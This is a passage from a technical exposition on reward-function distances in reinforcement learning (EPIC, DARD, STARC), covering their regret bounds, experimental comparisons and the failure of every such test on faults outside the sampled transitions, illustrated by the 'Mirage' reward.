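The third step takes a lot of computation because it pairs every transition in one batch with every draw in the other. With 32,768 draws in each, that makes about 1.07 billion reward queries. This is manageable for the small networks in the EPIC paper's experiments, but a large vision model that scores 1,000 transitions a second would need about twelve days. The third step also requires the reward for going from $s$ straight to an unrelated state $x$, which may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned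 Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions, since its training data contained nothing similar.

For rewards that depend only on the state in which the robot arrives, $m(s)$ is the same in every state, so canonicalisation subtracts a constant and EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the raw values. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this simplification in a benchmark for programs that predict how far a task has progressed. It computes the distance separately along each run and averages the results.

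Both parts of this procedure can mislead someone checking a correction. If the learned reward contains shaping, the shortcut produces the same false alarm as in the two-state example. Correlations within single runs don't measure differences between runs. A predictor could therefore add 5 to every reward in the failed runs without changing its average distance, although a robot trained on its output might then learn to fail.

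### What a distance of 0.27 means

A rollout test can't distinguish the grid rewards Path and Cliff when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. Gleave and colleagues computed this distance using uniform distributions over states and actions, and transitions in which every move succeeds. EPIC detects the difference without any slips because it compares the rewards for all moves in the grid, including those that the shared optimal policy never makes.

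A correlation of 0.85 is close enough here only if the floor isn't slippery, and the EPIC distance doesn't depend on how slippery the floor is. In the same grid, a reward called Sparse and its shaped, rescaled copy, Dense, look quite different when plotted, but the distance between them is exactly 0.

### Two other distances

Gleave and colleagues had no established reward distance to compare with EPIC, so they built two. The simpler one, episode-return correlation, takes a collection of complete runs, computes each run's return under both rewards, and converts the correlation between the returns into a Pearson distance. Researchers already plotted such returns against each other, and this distance summarises the plot in one number.

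The method works if every run starts in the same state. Shaping then shifts every return by the same constant, at least on long discounted runs, which doesn't change the correlation. If the starting state varies, shaping lowers each return by the potential of that run's starting state. Suppose half the runs start at the table and half at the sink, and someone shapes two unrelated rewards with the same very large potential at the sink. The starting state accounts for nearly all the variation in both sets of returns, so they correlate almost perfectly and the distance falls towards 0. If the potentials have opposite signs, the distance rises towards 1.

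The nearest-point method handles shaping and scale by searching all the shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the one closest to the other. It then divides that smallest difference by the difference that an all-zero reward would give in place of the first. Without the division, the result would depend on the scale of the second reward. Letting both rewards vary wouldn't help, since shrinking both towards zero would make any two rewards look identical.

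The result can depend on which reward comes first. Take two states in which the agent always stays put, with no discounting. Reward $A$ gives 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and reward $B$ gives 1 in both. Halving $A$ reduces its average difference from $B$ to 0.5, but no rescaling of $B$ reduces its average difference from $A$ below 1. Both rewards differ from the all-zero reward by an average of 1, so dividing by that difference gives a distance of 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. The method therefore doesn't produce a pseudometric, which would have to be symmetric.

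In larger problems, the nearest-point method searches by gradient descent on a neural network that represents the potential, and the search may stop early. Its estimates for the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper often exceeded 1, the theoretical maximum. The nearest-point method and episode-return correlation also failed in PointMass, a task in which an agent moves along a line to reach a target. One reward in this task is a shaped version of another, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while the nearest-point method gave 0.58 and episode-return correlation gave 0.56.

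The appendix lists the computing time for 25 comparisons between PointMass rewards, together with the average width of the 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Method | Time | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, coarse estimate | 17 seconds | 0.009 |
| EPIC, full estimate | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.002 |
| Episode-return correlation | 23 minutes | 0.005 |
| Nearest point | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.066 |

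The main text gives 31 hours for the nearest-point method, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With either figure, this method is the slowest and least precise of the three. The coarse EPIC estimate used 4,096 draws in each batch and three seeds, and its widest interval was 0.023. That is precise enough to distinguish a distance of 0.27 from zero, so a tester can start with the coarse estimate and run the full one only when two corrections give similar distances.

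Episode-return correlation captured a similarity between rewards that EPIC did not. In Hopper, the researchers compared rewards for running and for doing backflips, each either forwards or backwards. The EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflip reward was about 0.71, whereas episode-return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. It may be worth computing alongside EPIC when complete runs are available, but the researchers warn against using it alone.

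### Does a smaller distance mean a better policy?

The main evidence comes from PointMaze, the maze task from the rollout tests. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from each learned reward to the true one using transitions from three sources: a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Learned reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture | Correlation (random policy) |
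|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 0.997 |
| Preference comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | 0.991 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | 0.35 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −0.20 |

The state-action AIRL reward correlates negatively with the true reward, so on these transitions it is somewhat worse than an unrelated reward. The four distances rank the rewards in the same order as the returns that new policies earned in the same maze, and in both cases the large gap is between the preference reward and the AIRL rewards.

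Although the researchers collected all their transitions in the first maze, the distances also separated the rewards that worked after the wall moved from those that didn't. The distances didn't correctly rank the two good rewards in the changed maze, because the preference reward now trained the better policies. The researchers tested only four rewards in one simple task, so the results can't establish much more.

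The researchers also trained policies on frozen copies of the rewards from many points during learning. Distance and regret rose and fell together. This is stronger evidence than the four final values, and closer to how a tester would measure a reward after each round of feedback.

The comparison favours the two rewards that did well, because they were trained on transitions from the same kinds of runs that supplied the coverage. The choice of coverage can even make a good reward look bad. The regression reward trained good policies in both mazes, but its distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly zero, when the researchers used coverage from a random policy restricted to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The true reward probably varies little inside so small a square, and the Pearson correlation rescales whatever variation there is, so tiny errors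 there count as much as large ones would elsewhere.

EPIC still varied less with the coverage distribution than the alternatives did. Under the nearest-point method, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was when the transitions came from a random policy, but twice as far when they came from the expert. This ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5 for episode-return correlation, and from about 8 to about 5 for EPIC.

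*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a larger study, found no useful relation between EPIC distance and performance. It tests four methods that revise a reward over several rounds, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and four locomotion and reaching tasks. After each round, it measures the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the benchmark's reference reward. The distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 on the locomotion and reaching tasks, compared with 0.74. Further rounds brought the rewards no closer to the reference. Across all the rewards, the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, though it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks.

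This result is consistent with PointMaze. The study kept only the best reward from each round, which leaves out most of the bad rewards that a distance should detect. Its transitions came from a competent policy, so they contain few of the clumsy moves that a new policy makes while it learns. A benchmark score measures success at the task, which a robot can achieve with a reward quite unlike the reference. Still, a tester whose correction lowers the distance from 0.30 to 0.25 has little reason to expect better behaviour.

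A large drop in EPIC distance is stronger evidence, and other researchers already use EPIC this way. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies rewards from vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a written goal. It measures the EPIC distance to the true reward before and after fine-tuning and finds that it fell substantially in every environment. The paper concludes that fine-tuning improved the reward itself, and that the better policies aren't just a side effect of shaping. EPIC is well suited to supporting that conclusion because it ignores shaping, though it does so only for the transitions being compared.

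### The bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the regret. For finite sets of states and actions,

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the root mean square of the intended reward over the coverage distribution, and $K$ measures how well that distribution matches what the robot will do. At every time step, under either optimal policy, the probability that the robot makes a given transition must be at most $K$ times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that either policy makes, no $K$ satisfies this condition and the theorem gives no bound.

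To derive these factors, we first scale both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1. Their average absolute difference over the coverage distribution is then at most $2D_{\text{EPIC}}$. A policy makes each transition at most $K$ times as often as the coverage does, so switching from one reward to the other changes its average reward per step by at most $2K D_{\text{EPIC}}$, which adds up to at most $2K D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted run. This limit applies to each of the two optimal policies, which doubles it. Returning to the original scale multiplies the result by at most $4\|R\|_2$, because the canonical formula has four terms and none is larger than $\|R\|_2$.

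The bound can be extremely loose. Take a grid with nine states and five actions, and spread the coverage evenly over all $9 \times 5 \times 9 = 405$ combinations of state, action and next state. If the start is fixed and moves are certain, an optimal policy can make one particular transition with probability 1, while the coverage gives it a probability of 1 in 405. So $K$ is 405, and with a discount of 0.99,

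$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma} = \frac{16 \times 405}{0.01} = 648{,}000$$

Suppose every reward in this grid is either 1 or −1, so that $\|R\|_2 = 1$. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and no policy can have a regret above 200. At a distance of 0.27, the theorem's upper bound on regret is about 175,000. The bound falls below 200 only when the distance is below about 0.0003, which is less than the average width of the confidence intervals for the full EPIC estimate in PointMass.

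Leaving out impossible transitions reduces the factor. If moves are deterministic, only 45 of the 405 transitions can occur, and covering those evenly lowers the factor to 72,000. But this no longer meets the conditions of the proof, which assumes that the canonical rewards average zero over the coverage distribution. The EPIC paper shows this for states, actions and next states drawn independently from the distributions used in canonicalisation. Skalse and colleagues point out that using a different coverage distribution breaks some of the theory. The same steps still prove the regret bound if the standard deviation of the canonical intended reward over the coverage distribution replaces $4\|R\|_2$.

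Continuous states require the further assumption that neither reward changes abruptly between similar transitions. Otherwise someone could alter the reward on just the thin set of transitions that the optimal policy follows. A distance computed over a continuous distribution would give that set no weight, so the distance would stay the same however high the regret became.

If the distance is exactly zero with full coverage, the corrected reward leads to zero regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. No rollout test can certify this. Near zero, the theorem guarantees that the regret shrinks with the distance. Distances like those of the learned rewards in PointMaze are much too large for the bound to certify anything useful, so a tester who accepts such a reward is relying on the experiments. Skalse and colleagues also object that the bound compares the regret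 with the size of the rewards rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve.

A large distance doesn't prove that a correction has failed, either. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart but have zero regret when moves are deterministic. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies earn the same return there, so even opposite rewards have zero regret, and no reward distance can guarantee nonzero regret in every environment.

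## STARC metrics and their bounds on regret

Two rewards can be far apart under EPIC even though they order every policy in a kitchen the same way. EPIC removes shaping and scale but not redistribution over next states, which is how the two rewards for carrying a full cup differ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that redistribution alone can turn any reward into two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. DARD, the distance from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, rewrites rewards much as EPIC does but draws the next states in its averages from the transition dynamics. It is also designed to remove only shaping. The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove redistribution too, but each calculation is valid for only one set of dynamics.

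### Three steps

A STARC metric compares two rewards as follows.

1. **Canonicalise.** A linear function $c$ rewrites each reward, changing it only by shaping and redistribution. Two rewards get the same canonical form exactly when they differ by nothing else.
2. **Normalise.** Dividing each canonical reward by a norm $n$, a measure of its overall size, removes differences of scale. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
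3. **Take a distance** $m$ between the two results.

In symbols,

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\bigl(s(R_1), s(R_2)\bigr), \qquad s(R) = \frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

STARC is a family of metrics because the tester chooses $c$, $n$ and $m$. For $n$, the tester can use the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values), the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the $L_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute value), and $m$ can be any norm of the difference.

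The most practical canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return, under $R$, of a fixed policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$. Any policy works, provided the tester uses the same one for both rewards. Averaging over next states removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the two value terms cancel the shaping. The result is how much the robot gains or loses by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start.

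In the cup example, let $\pi$ choose quick and slow carrying equally often. Without a rug, both rewards average 1 for quick carrying and 0.5 for slow, so $V^\pi = 0.75$ under each. With a rug, the intended reward's average for quick carrying falls to −3, so its $V^\pi$ falls to −1.25.

| Canonical reward | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, no rug | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Corrected, no rug | +0.25 | −0.25 |
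| Intended, rug | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| Corrected, rug | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Adding the rug raises the distance from zero to its maximum because the normalised rewards become exact opposites, although neither reward function has changed. EPIC's formula doesn't include the dynamics, so it would give the same distance in both kitchens if the sampling distributions were the same.

### Estimating the distance by sampling

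In a small grid a program can calculate everything exactly. For larger environments, Skalse and colleagues describe a procedure that only requires drawing next states from the dynamics, not knowing their probabilities:

1. Fix a policy, such as one that acts at random, and record its transitions.
2. For each reward, train a network to predict $V^\pi$. The policy itself doesn't change during this training.
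3. Sample states and actions. For each pair, draw next states and average $R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')$.
4. Estimate the norms and the distance from averages over these samples. With the same $L_p$ norm for both, the total number of transitions cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know it.

The tester can instead subtract the mean from each canonical reward and use the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Subtracting a constant is a form of shaping, so the result is still a STARC metric. The same sampling works in continuous environments, though the theorems cover only finite ones.

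The paper also suggests computing $V^\pi$ in a separate environment built to make this easy. That removes shaping, but it doesn't remove redistribution if the dynamics differ. With values from the kitchen with the rug, the canonical rewards in the kitchen without it would be 2.25 and 1.75 for the intended reward, and 0.25 and −0.25 for the corrected one. The distance would no longer be zero, so the values should come from the same dynamics as the rest of the calculation.

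### Rewards as directions

One way to describe a policy is by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, s_{t+1} = s')$$

The policy's average return is then the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$ over all transitions. Geometrically, each policy is a point and the reward is a direction, and a policy's return is higher the further its point lies in that direction.

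The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, which has far fewer dimensions than there are transitions. A grid with nine states and five actions has 405 transitions, so a reward is a list of 405 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions and shaping for another nine. Changing the reward can affect how policies compare only in the remaining 36. Canonicalisation discards the other 369, and the distance then tracks the angle between the two rewards in those 36 dimensions.

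Skalse and Abate use a version in which this is exact. They choose the canonical form with the smallest $L_2$ norm, use $L_2$ throughout and halve the result, so an angle of $\theta$ between two canonicalised rewards gives a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$. EPIC uses the same scale, on which rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.

Suppose the agent that learned A > C > B from a user who wanted A > B > C chooses among the three at every step. The intended reward gives 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the learned reward gives 2, 0 and 1. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart, and the distance is 0.5. The agent still chooses A every time, so its regret is zero.

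### Soundness and completeness

The theorems therefore need a broader measure of harm than the regret of the optimal policy. Suppose someone replaces a policy $\pi_1$ with another, $\pi_2$, that the corrected reward rates at least as highly. How much can people lose by the intended reward, as a share of everything there was to gain or lose? The worst case is

$$W(R,\hat R) = \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2:\; J_{\hat R}(\pi_2)\,\ge\, J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)} \frac{J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)}$$

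In the example with A, B and C, the worst replacement is from a policy that chooses between A and B at random to one that always chooses C. Both policies get 1 per step under the learned reward. The intended reward falls from 1.5 to 0, out of a full range of 2, so $W$ is 75 per cent. Training that stops short of the optimum could cause part of this loss, even though the optimal policy has no regret.

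A distance $d$ is sound if some constant $U$ satisfies

$$W(R,\hat R) \le U \cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

for all pairs of rewards in the environment, and complete if some positive constant $L$ satisfies

$$W(R,\hat R) \ge L \cdot d(R,\hat R)$$

$W$ is undefined if every policy has the same return under the intended reward, so the formal definitions multiply both sides by the range of returns. Completeness also requires a distance of zero when neither reward distinguishes between any policies.

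Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, which protects against false passes. Completeness means that the distance must be small whenever the worst-case loss is small. This limits false alarms, but only for a tester who cares about all pairs of policies. One who cares only about the optimal policy would still consider the earlier distance of 0.5 a false alarm.

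These two properties also tie all such metrics together. If $d_1$ is complete with constant $L_1$ and $d_2$ is sound with constant $U_2$, then

$$L_1\, d_1 \le W \le U_2\, d_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_1 \le \frac{U_2}{L_1}\, d_2$$

The same argument works with the metrics swapped, so any two STARC metrics differ by at most constant factors. The paper concludes that no one should expect to improve substantially on STARC, which is true of guarantees that ignore constants. All STARC metrics treat the same rewards as equivalent, but two of them can give different answers about which of two imperfect corrections is closer to the intended reward.

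### Whether the constants are usable

The appendix proves that $U$ and $L$ exist but doesn't calculate them for any environment. $U$ is a product of factors that convert one norm into another. $L$ includes the diameter of a sphere that fits inside the solid of policies, along with factors whose existence follows from general facts about angles and norms. Both depend on the environment. A tester who measures a STARC distance of 0.2 can't tell from the theorem whether the worst-case loss is 2 per cent or 100 per cent.

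For one choice of norms, though, the proof does yield an explicit $U$. Divide each canonical reward by its range of returns, $\max_\pi J - \min_\pi J$, which the paper shows is a valid norm, and let the distance be the largest difference on any transition. A difference of at most $d$ at every step changes any policy's return by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Both policies in the comparison can be misjudged by that much, so

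$$W \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, d$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is 200, but normalised rewards tend to be small when the discount is close to 1, which partly offsets it. In the example with A, B and C, the returns range over 200, so the canonical rewards become (0.005, 0, −0.005) and (0.005, −0.005, 0). Their largest difference is 0.005, so the bound on $W$ is 100 per cent. That guarantees nothing, but it is fairly close to the true figure of 75 per cent. By contrast, EPIC's bound on the nine-state grid was hundreds of times larger than any possible regret.

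Calculating the range of returns requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward, which involves the training that a reward distance is supposed to avoid. The largest difference also has to be taken over every transition, and a sample can miss the transition where the rewards differ most. A program can calculate both quantities in a small grid with known dynamics. For a robot arm, no current version of STARC gives a usable bound on regret from a measured distance.

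### The case against EPIC and DARD

EPIC also has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. They criticize the bound because it depends on $\|R\|_2$, the size of the intended reward, which can be very large even when policies differ very little in the reward they obtain.

In the cup example, we can add 1,000 for a clean quick delivery and −9,000 for a spill to both the intended reward and its exact opposite. At a spill rate of one in ten, these additions average zero, so they don't change which policy is better under either reward. One reward still favours hurrying and the other still favours going slowly, so optimising the wrong one gives the largest possible regret. But the additions are so much larger than the difference between the rewards that the EPIC distance is close to zero. The EPIC bound still holds only because $\|R\|_2$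 has grown as well. A similar construction works in every environment, so EPIC is not sound in the sense above.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose only one action in one state ever earns a reward. One reward function gives it 1 if it leads to $x$ and 0.1 if it leads to $y$, and the other swaps these amounts. The action always earns something positive, so both reward functions rank policies by how often they take it, whatever the dynamics. Yet the EPIC distance between the two is above zero.

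The false pass requires enormous rewards that happen to cancel, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. EPIC also has the advantage that its bound holds for all dynamics at once, while two rewards with a STARC distance of zero in one kitchen can produce opposite preferences in the next. Skalse and colleagues reply that the tester can use the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work. That is good advice if someone can simulate that environment or collect transitions there.

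Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD has no regret bound. To canonicalise the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$, DARD subtracts, among other things, a discounted average of the rewards for going from states that can follow $s$ to states that can follow $s'$. This term depends jointly on $s$ and $s'$ and can't be written as a difference of potentials, so the canonical reward is not generally a shaped version of the original. It is therefore unclear whether the canonical reward orders policies as the original does. Canonicalising twice can also give a different result from canonicalising once.

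Impossible transitions can also affect DARD. The paper's example has three states that follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does. Both reward functions are zero on every possible transition, but on impossible ones each rewards a different action. Every policy gets zero reward under both, so the two are equivalent, yet DARD gives them a positive distance. The example assumes that the comparison includes impossible transitions. If it included only transitions in the loop, the difference would disappear, though in larger environments DARD's averages can include impossible transitions even then.

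Completeness is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' example of random next states, in which even opposite rewards cause no regret. Their example concerns a single distance that must apply to all dynamics, but a STARC metric recalculates the distance for each environment. In their environment both canonical rewards are zero, so the STARC distance is zero. The constant $L$ is also specific to one environment.

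### How closely the distances follow regret

To see whether the theory helps in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount of 0.95. For each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, so that the comparisons included both similar and unrelated rewards. This gave 49,152 pairs. They then calculated how well 223 pseudometrics correlated with regret, defined as the loss from swapping the two optimal policies, averaged over both directions and divided by the range of returns.

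| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| $L_2$, no canonicalisation | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| EPIC, weighted $L_2$ | 0.823 |
| STARC with VAL, $L_2$ | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, $L_1$ | 0.873 |
| VAL for shaping only, $L_1$ then weighted $L_1$ | 0.876 |

Every row except the last uses the same norm for normalising and comparing, and the weighted norms weight each transition by its probability. A linear fit on EPIC distance explains about 61 per cent of the variance in regret, compared with 73 per cent for STARC with $L_2$ and 76 per cent with $L_1$.

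The best distance in the study removes shaping but not redistribution, so it isn't a STARC metric. Weighting transitions by their probability seems to have much the same effect as removing redistribution, and it closes more than half the gap between EPIC and STARC with $L_2$. This makes sense because only about five of the 32 states in the study's environments could realistically follow any action, but the random rewards assigned values to all 32. The methods would probably differ less on a learned reward that varies less between next states.

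The choice of norm matters as much as the choice of method. The study tried 36 combinations of norms with VAL, all sound and complete, and their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. Fifteen did worse than EPIC in its original form. Without normalisation, VAL with $L_2$ had a correlation of only 0.146. VAL with $L_1$ is a good starting point for a tester who wants to use STARC. The theorems don't guarantee that the other combinations will work equally well.

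### Reacher, and the trouble with a fixed pass mark

The random environments allowed exact calculations. In a harder test, the same researchers used Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm whose fingertip has to reach a target. They estimated the distance from the true reward to several others, using VAL with a random policy and $L_2$. They didn't halve the result, so distances range from 0 to 2, and rewards at right angles are 1.41 apart.

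| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Cosine implied by the estimate | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Reward with a second, lesser target | 1.26 | 0.21 | Above 0 |
| Random reward | 1.38 | 0.05 | About 0 |
| Opposite reward | 1.71 | −0.46 | −1 |

The distances are in the right order, but the shaped copy should be at distance 0. In PointMass, a different and simpler task, the EPIC distance to a shaped copy was below 0.001. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the error arises because their estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise adds to the distance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated distance to the opposite reward was below 2 rather than above it. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, since they push the estimated angle between the rewards towards 90 degrees. These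 errors may come from the value networks, which have to cancel a large random shaping term, so even a small relative error leaves much of it behind.

A fixed pass mark makes little sense under these conditions. A tester who required an estimated distance below 0.5 would have rejected a reward that orders every policy correctly. Raising the mark to 1 would let that reward pass, but nobody knows which faulty rewards would also pass.

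Calibrating the estimator first is better. The tester can add random shaping to a copy of the reference reward and measure how far the copy appears to be from the original, then do the same with the reference's exact opposite. If the shaped copy scores 0.90, a corrected reward that scores 0.92 may be perfect or have a small fault. More samples and better value networks should lower the shaped copy's score. Until they do, the estimates are useful mainly for ranking candidate corrections that differ a lot.

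### What the value functions cost

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that VAL brings back much of the computation that reward distances were meant to avoid, because estimating $V^\pi$ is iterative and can be about as complex as some methods of finding an optimal policy. They also describe STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD in the random environments as marginal.

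The objection has some force, but evaluating a policy is easier than optimising one. The policy stays fixed, so there is no search for better behaviour that could get stuck. In a grid with 32 states, finding $V^\pi$ means solving 32 linear equations. The recorded transitions also don't depend on the reward, so a tester can collect them once, relabel them for each new correction and fit a new value network without moving the robot again, whereas a rollout test needs a new policy each time.

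VAL can be faster than EPIC when the reward model is slow to run. The large vision model that would need twelve days for EPIC's full sampling procedure could score a million recorded transitions for VAL in 17 minutes, though VAL also takes time to train the value network and score any extra next states. For a small, fast reward network, EPIC is simpler and probably quicker.

The stronger version of this worry is about accuracy. EPIC's averages become more precise with more samples, but a value network can remain wrong for some states no matter how many samples the tester draws after training it. The estimates were already poor in Reacher, which is small for a robotics task, with an 11-dimensional state and a two-dimensional action.

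### Rewards inferred with a wrong model of the person

So far, STARC has been more useful for proving things about reward learning than for testing individual rewards. Skalse and Abate use it to study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. The algorithm has to assume how behaviour follows from reward, for example that the person acts optimally, or that they choose better actions more often but not always. Real people fit none of these models exactly, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is slightly wrong.

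A change to a reward can leave behavior the same at one discount factor and alter it at a slightly different one. Suppose a person can walk from the table to the shelf directly or by way of the sink. We can change any reward by adding $0.9x$ for going from the table to the sink and subtracting $x$ for going on from the sink to the shelf. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the two changes cancel and the person behaves as before. If it is 0.89, the detour's value rises by $0.01x$. At $x = 1{,}000$ that is 10 points, which may be enough to reverse the choice.

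The person's behaviour therefore fits a set of rewards, some of which are nearly opposite when judged with the other discount. By the triangle inequality, a single inferred reward can't be much closer than 0.5 to both members of such a pair. By the theorem, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if the assumed discount is wrong, however small the error. Under the paper's formula, a right angle gives a distance of 0.71 and 60 degrees gives 0.5, although the paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A 60-degree disagreement is still a serious mistake, equal to the one between A > B > C and A > C > B.

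The same limit applies if the algorithm has the wrong transition dynamics. In the paper's example, an agent moves on a grid where each step may slip diagonally. Two rewards both average 1 for trying to move right and −1 for trying to move left, so they produce the same behaviour. But one is positive for moving straight right, while the other is negative for this and positive for the diagonal slips. If the ground stops being slippery, an agent optimising the first reward moves right, and an agent optimising the second moves left.

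Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference if a person is almost indifferent, because a tiny change in how often they choose each action is enough. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from shaping or redistribution. For the common models of noisy choice, even a slight error in the observed policy rules out any guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 1. However, the algorithm can be wrong about how noisy the person's choices are and still recover the right ordering of policies.

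These are worst cases, and the counterexample requires larger values of $x$ as the error in the discount shrinks. An algorithm biased toward simple or moderate rewards may never produce such values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problem, provided that the true reward remains among them. A tester can check how much the discount matters in a particular case by fitting the reward twice, with two discounts plausible for the person, and measuring the STARC distance between the results. If that distance is much larger than the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it, the inferred reward depends heavily on the discount, which nobody has measured.

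## Faults that lie outside the tested transitions

A rollout test and a reward distance both examine a sample of transitions, and neither can reveal a fault that lies outside the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how badly their own method can fail for this reason. In PointMaze, a task with a wall between the start and the goal, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, the "mirage", where it is higher than at the goal. The mirage is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so a policy that moves at random rarely reaches it, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

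New policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 on average, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for Mirage and two learned rewards from the same experiments.

| Source of the transitions | Regression | AIRL, state only | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 35.8 | 572 | 17.0 |
| Expert | 33.7 | 520 | 0.05 |
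| Mixture of the two | 26.1 | 404 | 397 |
| Policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 206 | 710 | 0.05 |
| States drawn from a normal distribution | 398 | 541 | 0.06 |

With expert coverage, Mirage looks perfect because it scores 0.05, the same as the true reward compared with itself. With random coverage, it scores better than the regression reward, which trained good policies. The mixture reveals the fault because it switches between the expert and random policies within a run, with a probability of 5 per cent at each step. The expert often takes the point round the wall, and random moves then carry it away from the goal. On this mixture, Mirage scores about as badly as the state-only AIRL reward, which is roughly right, since new policies trained on that AIRL reward earned −27.3.

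The last two rows show that testing on a badly behaved policy or a broad distribution of states doesn't guarantee finding the fault. A policy can go wrong in one corner and never visit the mirage. The normal distribution spreads its states very widely, but most of them probably fall outside the maze.

The 95 per cent interval for the random-policy estimate runs from 3.5 to 35.2, while the intervals for the regression and preference rewards stay within 1 per cent of their estimates. An interval that wide suggests that a few rare transitions account for most of the distance, so a tester who sees one should look at those transitions before accepting the average. The estimate with expert coverage has no such wide interval.

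### Why training found the mirage

Training found a state that random coverage nearly missed, even though it also starts with more or less random moves, because it keeps changing which transitions the policy makes. When some actions earn more reward than expected, the training algorithm makes them more likely. A few accidental visits to the mirage among a million steps therefore lead to more visits, until the policy spends most of its time there. The coverage distribution, by contrast, stays fixed, so if one transition in 10,000 is near the mirage, those transitions get a weight of 1 in 10,000 however many samples the tester draws.

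The regret formula shows why overpayment matters so much. The trained policy $\pi_{\hat R}$ earns at least as much under the corrected reward as the best policy $\pi_R$ does, so

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \underbrace{J_R(\pi_R) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_R)}_{\text{underrating the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\hat R}) - J_R(\pi_{\hat R})}_{\text{overrating the trained policy}}$$

Underrating a state does harm only if the best policy goes there, but overrating any state the robot can reach can do harm, because training may produce a policy that goes there.

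A rollout test can miss a mirage too. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including theirs and the rollout test, gives information only about the transitions it visits. Suppose reaching a mirage requires taking the correct exit at each of 20 junctions with two exits. Random moves would succeed in about one attempt in a million, so training would probably never find the mirage, and the reward would pass the test. A better exploration algorithm might find the mirage a year later.

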